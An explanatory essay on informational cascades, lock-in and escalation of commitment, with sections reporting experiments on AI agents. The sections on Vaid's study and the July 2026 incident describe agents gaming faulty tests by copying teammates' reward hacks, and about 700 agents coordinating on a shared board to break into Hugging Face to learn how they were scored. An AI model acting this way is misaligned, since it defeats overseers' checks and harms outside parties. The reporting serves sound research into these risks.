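*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible agents can copy a mistake. An informational cascade begins when an agent's best choice is to follow the agents before it, whatever its own information suggests.

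Suppose companies choose one after another between two suppliers, A and B. At the start, A and B are equally likely to be the better supplier. Each company runs a private test that identifies the better one two times in three. It can see which supplier earlier companies chose, but not their test results. A result in favour of A doubles the odds that A is better, because that result is twice as likely when A is better (2/3) as when B is (1/3).

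The first company has only its own test to go on. Say it chooses A. If the second company's test also favours A, it chooses A too. If the test favours B, the two results cancel, and we can assume that the company goes with its own. (In the original model it tosses a coin, which changes the numbers but not the argument.)

If the first two companies both chose A, the third can infer that both their tests favoured A, which makes the odds 4 to 1 that A is better. If its own test favours B, the odds halve to 2 to 1, so A still has a 67% probability of being the better choice. The third company therefore chooses A whatever its test shows.

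The fourth company can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third company's choice. It faces the same 4 to 1 odds and also chooses A, as does every company after it. Once 1,000 companies have chosen A, the evidence for A still consists of two tests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), describes this as a "complete blockage of learning".

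The companies can easily settle on the wrong supplier. The first two companies' tests both favor the better supplier with probability 4/9 and both favor the worse one with probability 1/9. Otherwise their choices cancel out, and the next two companies choose as if they were the first. The companies therefore settle on the better supplier 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. There is a 98% chance that they have started copying one another by the time ten have chosen. If 101 companies had published their test results and gone with the majority, they would have chosen wrongly less than one time in a thousand.

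An information cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. Suppose a trade magazine publishes one new test that favours B and is no more reliable than anyone else's. The odds for A fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. A company whose own test also favours B now sees even odds and goes with its test, so later companies can again learn something from its choice. Lecture notes from Ohio State University mention oat bran and red wine as habits that a small amount of public news can set off in this way. But only companies that have not yet signed are free to act on the new evidence, because the other 1,000 still have contracts with A.

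Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), using private signals that were right two times in three. Earlier choices gave somebody good reason to ignore a private signal in 56 rounds, and cascades formed in 41 of them. People seem to trust their own information more than the model assumes. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) and found that the average participant went against a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. Participants who follow their own signals this often earn less money, but later participants can learn more from their choices.

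The model also assumes that the tests fail independently. If two companies used the same faulty laboratory, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one result, and a third company that counts it as two independent results will be too confident. Copies of the same AI model are likely to have this problem because they tend to misread the same evidence in the same way.

### Copying because it pays to match

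*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes agents choosing one after another between two technologies, each of which improves as more agents adopt it. Suppose agents arrive in random order, half of them valuing A at 10 more than B and half valuing B at 10 more than A. Each also gains 0.5 for every earlier adopter of the technology it chooses. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even agents that prefer B will choose A, because a lead of 20 is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10. Every later agent then chooses A too.

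It takes 400 arrivals on average for one technology to get 20 ahead of the other, and which one does depends only on chance. If agents gained nothing from fellow adopters, early luck would average out and each technology would keep about half the market. Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, stresses that small events do not always average out when each adoption makes further adoption more likely. Economists call this path dependence because the outcome depends on the order of past events.

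Somebody who wants a newcomer to choose B must make up the difference. For an agent that prefers B, the payment needed is

payment = 0.5 × A's lead − 10

The payment needed to win the next agent for B is 40 when A leads by 100 adopters and 490 when A leads by 1,000. Each new adopter of A adds 0.5 to this payment.

Moving agents that have already adopted A is harder. Suppose 101 agents use A, then learn from experience that B is better by 10 for each of them. Each agent gets a benefit of 50 from sharing A with 100 others. A lone user of B would get only the 10, so the first agent needs a payment of 40 to move. That move makes A slightly worse and B slightly better, so the second agent needs 39, the third 38, and the fortieth 1. The payments total 820, and the remaining agents then move without one. If all 101 moved at the same time, nobody would need a payment and each would be 10 better off.

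Economists call the agents' starting position lock-in: no agent gains by switching alone, even though all would gain by switching together. It gets worse as the group grows:

| Users of A | Payment to the first to move | Total payments, one by one | Total gain once all have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 15 | 120 | 510 |
| 101 | 40 | 820 | 1,010 |
| 201 | 90 | 4,095 | 2,010 |
| 401 | 190 | 18,145 | 4,010 |

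With 201 users, the payments total twice the users' gain. A joint move also has costs, such as new equipment and training, but these grow roughly in proportion to the number of users, while the payments grow roughly with the square of that number. A sponsor might avoid paying by promising 40 to any agent that moves and finds that too few others have followed. If the agents believe the promise, they all move and the sponsor owes nothing.

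These figures are for agents that look only at how many users each technology has now. Arthur found that expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse, since an agent that expects A to win has a reason to join before A's lead reaches 20. Expectations can also help agents move together, if everyone believes the move will happen.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which typewriter makers adopted in the 1870s. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout meant to be faster. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY survived because a typist's skills had to match the machine, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and typists who had learned one layout could not easily switch to another.

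The argument holds only if Dvorak's layout is better, and much of the evidence for that came from the US Navy. According to the Library of Congress (2023), production reportedly rose by about 74% in the Navy's test, and Dvorak was the Navy's efficiency expert at the time. After another trial in 1956, the federal government decided to keep QWERTY. In that trial, typists retraining on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved more slowly than a group that practised on QWERTY.

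Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the typing experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They cite three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak's layout was faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Suppose the true figure is 5% and retraining takes 100 hours. Someone who types two hours every working day would save under six minutes a day and need more than four years to recover the retraining time. Keeping QWERTY would then be reasonable for most typists even if nobody else used it.

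For decades, computer users have been able to change their keyboard layout in a menu, without buying a machine or persuading an employer, but few have done so. If the need to match other people's machines had been the main obstacle, many more would probably have switched. It seems more likely that the gain is too small to justify the practice needed to learn a new layout.

Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the modest claim that the past influences the future from the "juicy version", in which people get stuck with choices that are no longer appropriate. QWERTY supports the modest claim, since early events probably decided which layout people use, but nobody has shown that people are much worse off as a result.

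### Organisations and power stations

Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch applied path dependence to single organisations in *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009). They describe an initial phase of open choice, a second in which one option begins to reinforce itself, and a final phase of lock-in, when managers can still vary the details but not the course. They list four ways an option can reinforce itself, all of which could occur in a hospital with a new records system. Staff get faster with practice, and departments save effort by following the same procedures. The hospital buys billing software that works only with that system. New managers support the system because they expect everyone else to.

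It is difficult to prove that agents have followed one another into a choice that is hard to leave. A hospital may keep its records system for twenty years because switching is too hard, because the system suits it, or because its managers don't want to admit that they wasted money. Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand argue in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* (2010) that case histories cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different start. They recommend simulations and experiments.

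Some industries offer a better comparison because chance gave similar places different starts. In *Estimating Path Dependence in Energy Transitions* (2016), Kyle Meng studied American power stations in places where coal had temporarily become easier or harder to obtain. These changes affected which fuel the next two generations of power stations used, and the effect grew stronger. This is direct evidence of carbon lock-in, Gregory Unruh's term for how fossil-fuel equipment and the institutions around it sustain each other.

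Such equipment also lasts a long time. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and other fuel-burning equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if owners ran them as in the past. That was more than the 420 to 580 billion tonnes they gave as the remaining budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C. The estimate ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long owners keep the equipment.

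Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change a locked-in technology, but Britain's experience with coal suggests an exception. Coal supplied about 40% of British electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in 2024. A carbon tax on power stations helped, along with pollution rules, cheap gas and subsidised wind farms. A coal station does not need other coal stations to sell its electricity, so its owner can close it without waiting for anyone else. A tax can work in such cases because it only has to outweigh the value of the old equipment. It works less well where a user who switches alone would be cut off from the rest.

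### Moving on the same day

A group can reverse a choice together even when no member can reverse it alone, as railways in the American South did with their track gauge. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, points out that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. Most southern railways had rails five feet apart, about three inches farther apart than in the North. A southern line that converted by itself would have lost its connections with its neighbours. The companies therefore agreed on a date, and over two days in 1886 their workers moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track.

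Sweden did something similar when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum 83% of voters rejected the change, but parliament approved it in 1963. On 3 September 1967, traffic stopped at 4:50 in the morning, crossed to the other side of the road, and started again at 5:00.

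A sensible driver would not have switched a day early for any payment. The joint switch cost about 628 million kronor, or 80 per inhabitant, for work such as replacing signs and putting bus doors on the other side. It would probably have cost less in 1955, because the number of cars roughly tripled between then and the switch. Insurance claims fell for a few weeks afterward, presumably because drivers were careful, and then returned to normal.

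Sweden had a parliament that could choose the date and police who could enforce it. The southern railways had no such authority, but the companies were few enough to negotiate with one another. Thousands of AI agents working for different firms might have neither advantage.

### Conventions among AI agents

Researchers can restart a group of AI agents from the same point many times, which nobody can do with a hospital or a country. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents had a memory of their last five games but no information that they belonged to a larger group.

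With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 settled about as quickly. Matching the last partner was enough to create a common convention, though no agent was trying to.

The groups also developed preferences that their members had lacked. In a version with only two letters, agents running Llama 3.1 started out choosing Q and M about equally often, so testing them individually before their first game would have shown no bias. They nearly always kept a letter after a match and changed it after a mismatch. But they reacted slightly differently to the same history when Q and M were swapped. By their third game they chose M 56% of the time, and the preference grew in later games.

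The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. In similar experiments with people, it took about 25% of the group. For the AI agents, it ranged from 2% (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups running Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure.

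These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. The game also makes a convention unusually easy to leave, because the agents forget everything older than five games and have built nothing that depends on the letter. If they had spent a month writing software that relied on it, the same minority might still persuade them to switch, but they would then have a month of work to redo.

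### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents copy reward hacking even though their instructions forbid it. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

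Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. A single accepted cheat had most of the effect:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
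| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is probably so much higher than the 7% because agents were told, in one sentence, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, adding only that sentence raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

Agents in these experiments gained nothing when more of the others cheated, so they were copying for information. A teammate's cheat showed that a trick worked, and the label showed that the system would allow it. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Rejecting a cheat removed the sign that the system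 would allow it, but agents could still see how it was done. Deleting the code as well might make the system safer, though Vaid did not test this.

The copying was easy to interrupt early, as information cascades are in the economists' model. When a record contained one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled one. This is a reason to let other agents comment on work before a system approves it.

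The copying also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code submissions from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

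How long the cheating habit lasted depended on what the agents carried forward. When a new problem followed in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting new agents may therefore be an easy way to end the copying, but it does not repair code that the old agents have already submitted.

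Claude Opus 5.5 did not join in, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But other researchers found an earlier Claude model more prone to copy cheats than one of OpenAI's, so which model copies more may depend on the task. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

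In July 2026, AI agents followed one another into a real attack. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake, and had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent had set up a shared message board and that about 1,200 agents used it. About 700 went on to help break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass without solving the tasks.

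Before the attack, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack when one of them showed that a way in worked, and the share then rose suddenly to above 90%. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers.

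Agents seem to have copied one another for both reasons. Other agents learned from a successful break-in that the approach was worth pursuing. Each additional participant also made the group more likely to find a trick that all of them could use. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

The board also developed conventions, and one started slowly, as Arthur's model would predict. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it because nobody else was using mailboxes. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, made its own and told others how to use it. Other agents copied the idea, and one mailbox eventually collected 124 entries.

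It is hard to say how many of the 700 would have misbehaved alone. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% therefore describes agents who were probably more willing than most, and it is weak evidence of how an average agent would respond. Anderson also knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack, so the group may never have received the kind of early warning that worked in Vaid's experiments. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

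## Why do people and AI agents persist in a failing course?

People stay with failing projects even when they could leave at any time, and sometimes spend more on them because they have already spent so much. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. It makes the projects harder to reverse, because other people have longer to build on them.

Sunk costs should not affect the decision to continue or stop. But someone who continues isn't necessarily letting them do so, because finishing may take little additional money or effort, or stopping may take a lot. Experimenters try to tell the difference by varying what happened before the decision while keeping people's prospects the same.

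### Staw's experiment

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, working paper 1974, journal article 1976) describes the best-known experiment, in which 240 business students played the financial vice-president of a company with falling profits. Half chose one of two divisions to receive $10 million for research. They then read that this division had done well or badly over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first.

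The table shows the average amount that each group gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

| | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen the division | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| A predecessor had chosen it | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Only students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it more than half the money. They gave it $3.64 million more than students who had inherited the same failing division. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people invest more in the hope of proving their first decision right.

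Students who had inherited the decision also gave slightly more after bad results than after good ones. They had no decision of their own to justify, so they may have thought a struggling division needed the research more. The best evidence for self-justification is therefore the difference between the two groups after bad results.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's public record of replications lists a 2022 attempt to reproduce *Knee-deep in the big muddy* as mixed. Personal responsibility probably matters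 in some settings, but its effect is less reliable than its fame suggests.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending with real money. A university theatre randomly charged its first 60 season-ticket buyers either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Excluding six people who had come as couples, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. All of them already had their tickets, so the price they had paid should not have affected whether they attended.

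The groups were small, with 17 to 19 people in each, and the difference only just passed a lenient statistical test. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if people were trying to get their money's worth. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays, so if the effect was real, it faded within months.

In a questionnaire, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a rival launched a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget. When the company had spent nothing and could put its last $1 million into such a plane, only 10 of 60 would have done so.

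Arkes and Blumer worried that students might have expected a $1 million plane to be a poor one, so they ran another version in which the new project cost $10 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes. But only the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Some of the 41 who chose to finish may have done so because finishing was cheap, not because of the money already spent.

Later experiments provide stronger evidence. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated an earlier set of experiments, this time with 821 people, and found sunk-cost effects for money and, in one study, for time. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of decades of research, found that sunk costs, personal responsibility and closeness to completion all tended to increase persistence. A meta-analysis can exaggerate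 an effect if researchers leave failed experiments unpublished, so the failures to reproduce Staw's result are a reason to expect smaller effects than the average suggests.

### Why people put in more

If self-justification causes escalation, a new decision-maker should find it easier to stop. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several experiments in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, found conditional support in a working organisation for having different people make the first and later decisions. However, the experiments reported in *Vicarious entrapment* found that people who felt connected to the first decision-maker could take over the commitment along with the project. A manager's former deputy may therefore find it little easier to stop the project than the manager would.

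A loss can also make people more willing to gamble. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, each extra pound lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is its square root, so that losing £100 hurts by 10 and losing £200 by 14.1. Someone who is already £100 down can accept the loss or stake another £100 on a chance of breaking even. If the chance of winning is 29%, the expected pain of gambling is 0.71 × 14.1, or about 10, the same as accepting the loss. The gamble therefore feels worthwhile at any chance above 29%, even though it loses money on average when the chance is below 50%.

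Wishful forecasts may also keep people on a failing course. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate a radar-proof plane's chance of financial success. Students with a nearly finished project gave it 41% on average, and those starting afresh gave it 34%. The researchers couldn't tell whether optimism led students to continue or students became optimistic to justify continuing.

People may also persist because they are close to finishing. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993), Donald Conlon and Howard Garland independently varied how much a company had spent on a project and how much of it was complete. Willingness to continue depended mainly on how complete the project was, and the amount spent had little effect of its own. In most real projects, spending and completion rise together, so an observer can easily mistake a desire to finish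 for a sunk-cost effect.

People also dislike undoing progress. In experiments reported in *Doubling-back aversion* (Dolan, 2025), many people kept to a longer route when turning back would have saved time and effort. Their reluctance came from how they thought about the work already done and the work still to do, not from misjudging the distances. People may reject the easiest repair for a mistake for the same reason, if it means returning to an earlier state.

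Organisations also give people reasons to persist with failing projects. Companies often review new products at set stages so that they can cancel the weak ones. Schmidt, in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, notes that many products with poor forecasts pass these reviews anyway and fail in the market at much higher cost. The person presenting a project may have promised results to a superior, hired a team or built a career on it, and the colleagues judging it may soon need support for their own projects.

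Supporters of a project can deliberately exploit this tendency to persist. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. Once enough steel and concrete was in the ground, the executive said, "no one in their right mind will stop us."

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In the mid-1960s the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which supplied electricity east of New York City, planned a nuclear plant at Shoreham that would cost about $75 million and open in 1973. LILCO finished building it in 1984, and only then did the public stop it from going into commercial operation. The plant had cost more than $5 billion by the time LILCO gave it up in 1989.

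Jerry Ross and Barry Staw traced LILCO's decisions in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993). The project looked sound at first because demand for electricity was growing quickly and engineers expected nuclear power to be cheap. LILCO then enlarged the design, regulators added safety requirements, and construction went slowly. Each cost increase could seem like the final one, and by the late 1970s the company had spent so much that cancelling would have threatened its survival.

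American states regulate electricity prices. A company can normally charge its customers for a plant that serves them, but regulators may refuse to let it charge for one it has abandoned. If the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had cancelled its Shoreham nuclear plant, its shareholders might have had to absorb billions of dollars in losses, whereas customers would have paid for most of the plant if it had opened. Managers therefore had a strong reason to finish it, even if they cared nothing about past spending or their own pride.

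Other people had come to rely on the plant too. Construction unions wanted the jobs, and the local school district drew most of its revenue from taxes on the site. The federal government and the nuclear industry feared that a defeat at Shoreham would encourage opponents elsewhere. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area around Shoreham. In 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where Shoreham is, decided that a safe evacuation was impossible. The state's governor, Mario Cuomo, refused to approve any plan.

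LILCO kept going, and in 1985 it began testing the reactor at low power, which made sense only if the plant was going to open. The tests produced almost no useful electricity, but they contaminated the reactor and so made it much more expensive to dismantle.

The dispute ended in 1989, when LILCO agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 and never operate it, and the state in return supported a series of price rises. Customers paid most of the cost but received no power from the plant. The company withdrew because the state had made stopping affordable, and there is little sign that its managers had changed their minds about the plant.

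Shoreham is therefore a mixed example of escalation. Early optimism and reluctance to admit failure probably kept the project going through the 1970s. By the 1980s, finishing was in LILCO's interest, even if it was a bad choice for Long Island as a whole, so telling the company to ignore sunk costs would have achieved little.

### When persistence is rational

Case histories like Shoreham's also exaggerate how often persistence is a mistake, because researchers look for famous failures. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* summarises a 1981 article in which Staw himself asked whether "escalation" was just a label for decisions that had turned out badly. The Sydney Opera House cost about 14 times its original budget and opened ten years late, but few people now wish its builders had stopped.

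Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that sensible people should often take past spending into account. Past spending can be informative, because a project that has absorbed a lot of work may be close to success. It can also limit the alternatives, because somebody who has spent most of a budget can't afford to start again. Finally, a reputation for finishing things encourages others to cooperate. For example, a supplier is more willing to build a special part for a company that rarely abandons its projects.

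*A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) adds that stopping costs may be crucial to the decision. All of these reasons concern the future, so they don't conflict with the rule that sunk costs are irrelevant. An outsider who sees only that a company has spent a lot and is still spending therefore can't tell whether it is making a mistake.

Suppose a retailer has spent £8 million on warehouse software. The finished system would be worth £5 million, and stopping now would cost £1 million in cancelled contracts. The £8 million is gone either way, so the choice depends on the cost of finishing.

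| Cost to finish | Result of finishing | Result of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 million | £2 million gain | £1 million loss | Finish |
| £6 million | £1 million loss | £1 million loss | Either |
| £7 million | £2 million loss | £1 million loss | Stop |

In the first row, finishing leaves the retailer £3 million better off than stopping, even though it will have spent £11 million on a system worth £5 million. In the last row, a manager who continues "because we've already spent £8 million" is escalating. One way to check for escalation is to ask whether the manager would make the same decision if the company had spent only £1 million so far, with the same costs and benefits still to come.

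Damage to the company's reputation can make finishing the better choice. If cancelling would cost the retailer another £2 million in worse terms from suppliers, stopping loses £3 million and finishing is right even at £7 million. But reputation is an easy excuse, so a manager who relies on it should be able to say which suppliers would react and how. A manager whose own reputation is at stake, such as one who would lose a promotion by cancelling, may have a good private reason to continue, but the company bears the loss.

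A company can also persist because its estimates are wrong, even if its arithmetic is right. Suppose the manager reports at every annual review that another £3 million will finish the software, and the company spends it each time. After three reviews it has spent another £9 million, although every decision was correct on the figures presented. If the team's earlier projects had cost two and a half times their estimates, £7.5 million would have been a better forecast than £3 million, and the company should have stopped at the first review. Asking about sunk costs will not reveal this kind of escalation, because the error is in the forecast.

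### AI agents in business stories

AI agents have no careers to protect, but they learn from text written by people who do. Researchers have mostly used short business scenarios to test whether these agents persist in a failing course.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies, 2,000 of them close to the original design. When the model had chosen the division itself, it gave that division $4.65 million of the $20 million after bad results and $14.41 million after good ones. When a predecessor had chosen the division, the model gave it $5.18 million after bad results and $14.19 million after good ones. The model moved money away from failing divisions, and slightly more so when it had chosen them itself, which is the opposite of what Staw found.

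A change in the experiment's design may have made the model more careful about the failing division. Staw's students wrote their names on the case materials to make them feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues instead told the model that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement, a warning that could make people more careful too.

When the model only advised a vice-president, it never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it supported moving money out of one in only 12.6% of cases. After good results, it supported moving away from the successful division 86% of the time. An adviser who followed the evidence would do nearly the reverse, so these scores are weak evidence of good judgement.

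The same model behaved very differently when Barkett and colleagues had it play a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. This may reflect accurate role-play more than poor reasoning, since an executive with those stock options could even benefit from supporting the division. The result still matters because developers often give agents detailed roles, and a role that ties an agent to one project may change its decisions.

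Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Bose compared the model's decisions with and without a sentence about past investment, in 12 versions of the test that varied the story, the model's assigned personality, and whether the instructions named the experiment. The sentence made no difference in nine versions and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three. The comparable effect in people is about 35 points.

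However, Bose's stories stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. A model given this information will probably choose to abandon the project nearly every time, so the experiment could hardly detect an effect of past spending. Managers of real projects seldom receive such a clear assessment, and making it is the difficult part of the analysis. The experiment shows that this model can ignore sunk costs when it is told that abandoning the project is more cost-effective.

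Other tests that use stories have produced conflicting results. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models advised continuing with failing projects when the question mentioned sunk costs, while Bose cites a study of eight models that found weak or negligible effects. Huang and colleagues also warned three older models that mental shortcuts can cause errors. The warning lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a set of judgement problems that included sunk costs, so advice in an agent's instructions may not reliably prevent such errors.

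### AI agents with a history of failure

A working agent usually has to notice that its approach is failing from a long record of what it has tried, not from a summary of its situation. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this by asking models to answer questions about invented people and organisations using a small collection of documents. One route through the documents led to the answer and another did not.

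Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu filled its record with ten searches along the dead-end route. In a comparison condition, it held ten searches of similar length on unrelated documents, so that a long record alone could not explain any difference. Neither record used up the agent's allowance of 12 searches and readings. The researchers counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the useful route.

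With an empty record, all nine models switched every time. With the unrelated record, eight of them still always switched. The record of failed searches reduced switching in eight of the nine models:

| Model | Switched after unrelated searches | Switched after failed searches | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
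| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |

This effect is modest for most models, because they still switched in more than four out of five cases. Qwen3-Next was the exception, and its switching had fallen sharply after only two failed searches.

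Self-justification doesn't seem to explain why the agents persisted. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu summarised the same failed work and described it either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching between the two descriptions in any model. The agents may have treated past searches as a guide to what to do next. The instructions may also have contributed. They asked the agent to continue its investigation "from where you left off", which, after a run of failed searches, could read as an order to keep using the same approach.

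If so, a common remedy for human escalation may not work with AI agents. Replacing the manager helps if the old one was defending a decision. But a new agent that receives the old agent's full record could persist in the same course, because the record itself causes the persistence. A short statement of the goal, the remaining options and their costs might be a safer handover, though Xiao and Yu didn't test one.

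Another version of the experiment had no invented history. The search tool returned results that favoured the dead end for the first five searches and normal results after that. Many agents never made a sixth search. Claude Opus 5 nearly always did, and then switched in 85% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one in only 39% of trials, and switched in about half of those. An agent can therefore fail to change course because it stops searching too early, which has the same result as escalation but is a different mistake.

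### Games in which switching destroys progress

The agent in Xiao and Yu's task lost no progress when it changed direction. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a fishing game in which the player does lose progress by switching. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each full net earns a point. Every turn brings a new offer of each animal. Switching to another animal empties the net, but the offers sometimes change so much that starting again is the better choice.

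The researchers calculated the gain from switching at which each player was equally likely to stay or leave. This gain would be zero for a perfect player. Healthy people averaged 3.17, so they often stayed when they should have left. GPT-5 averaged 4.55 and filled fewer nets than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2.49, and Qwen3 32B, at 2.67, persisted about as much as people. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, scored −1.68 because it switched too readily.

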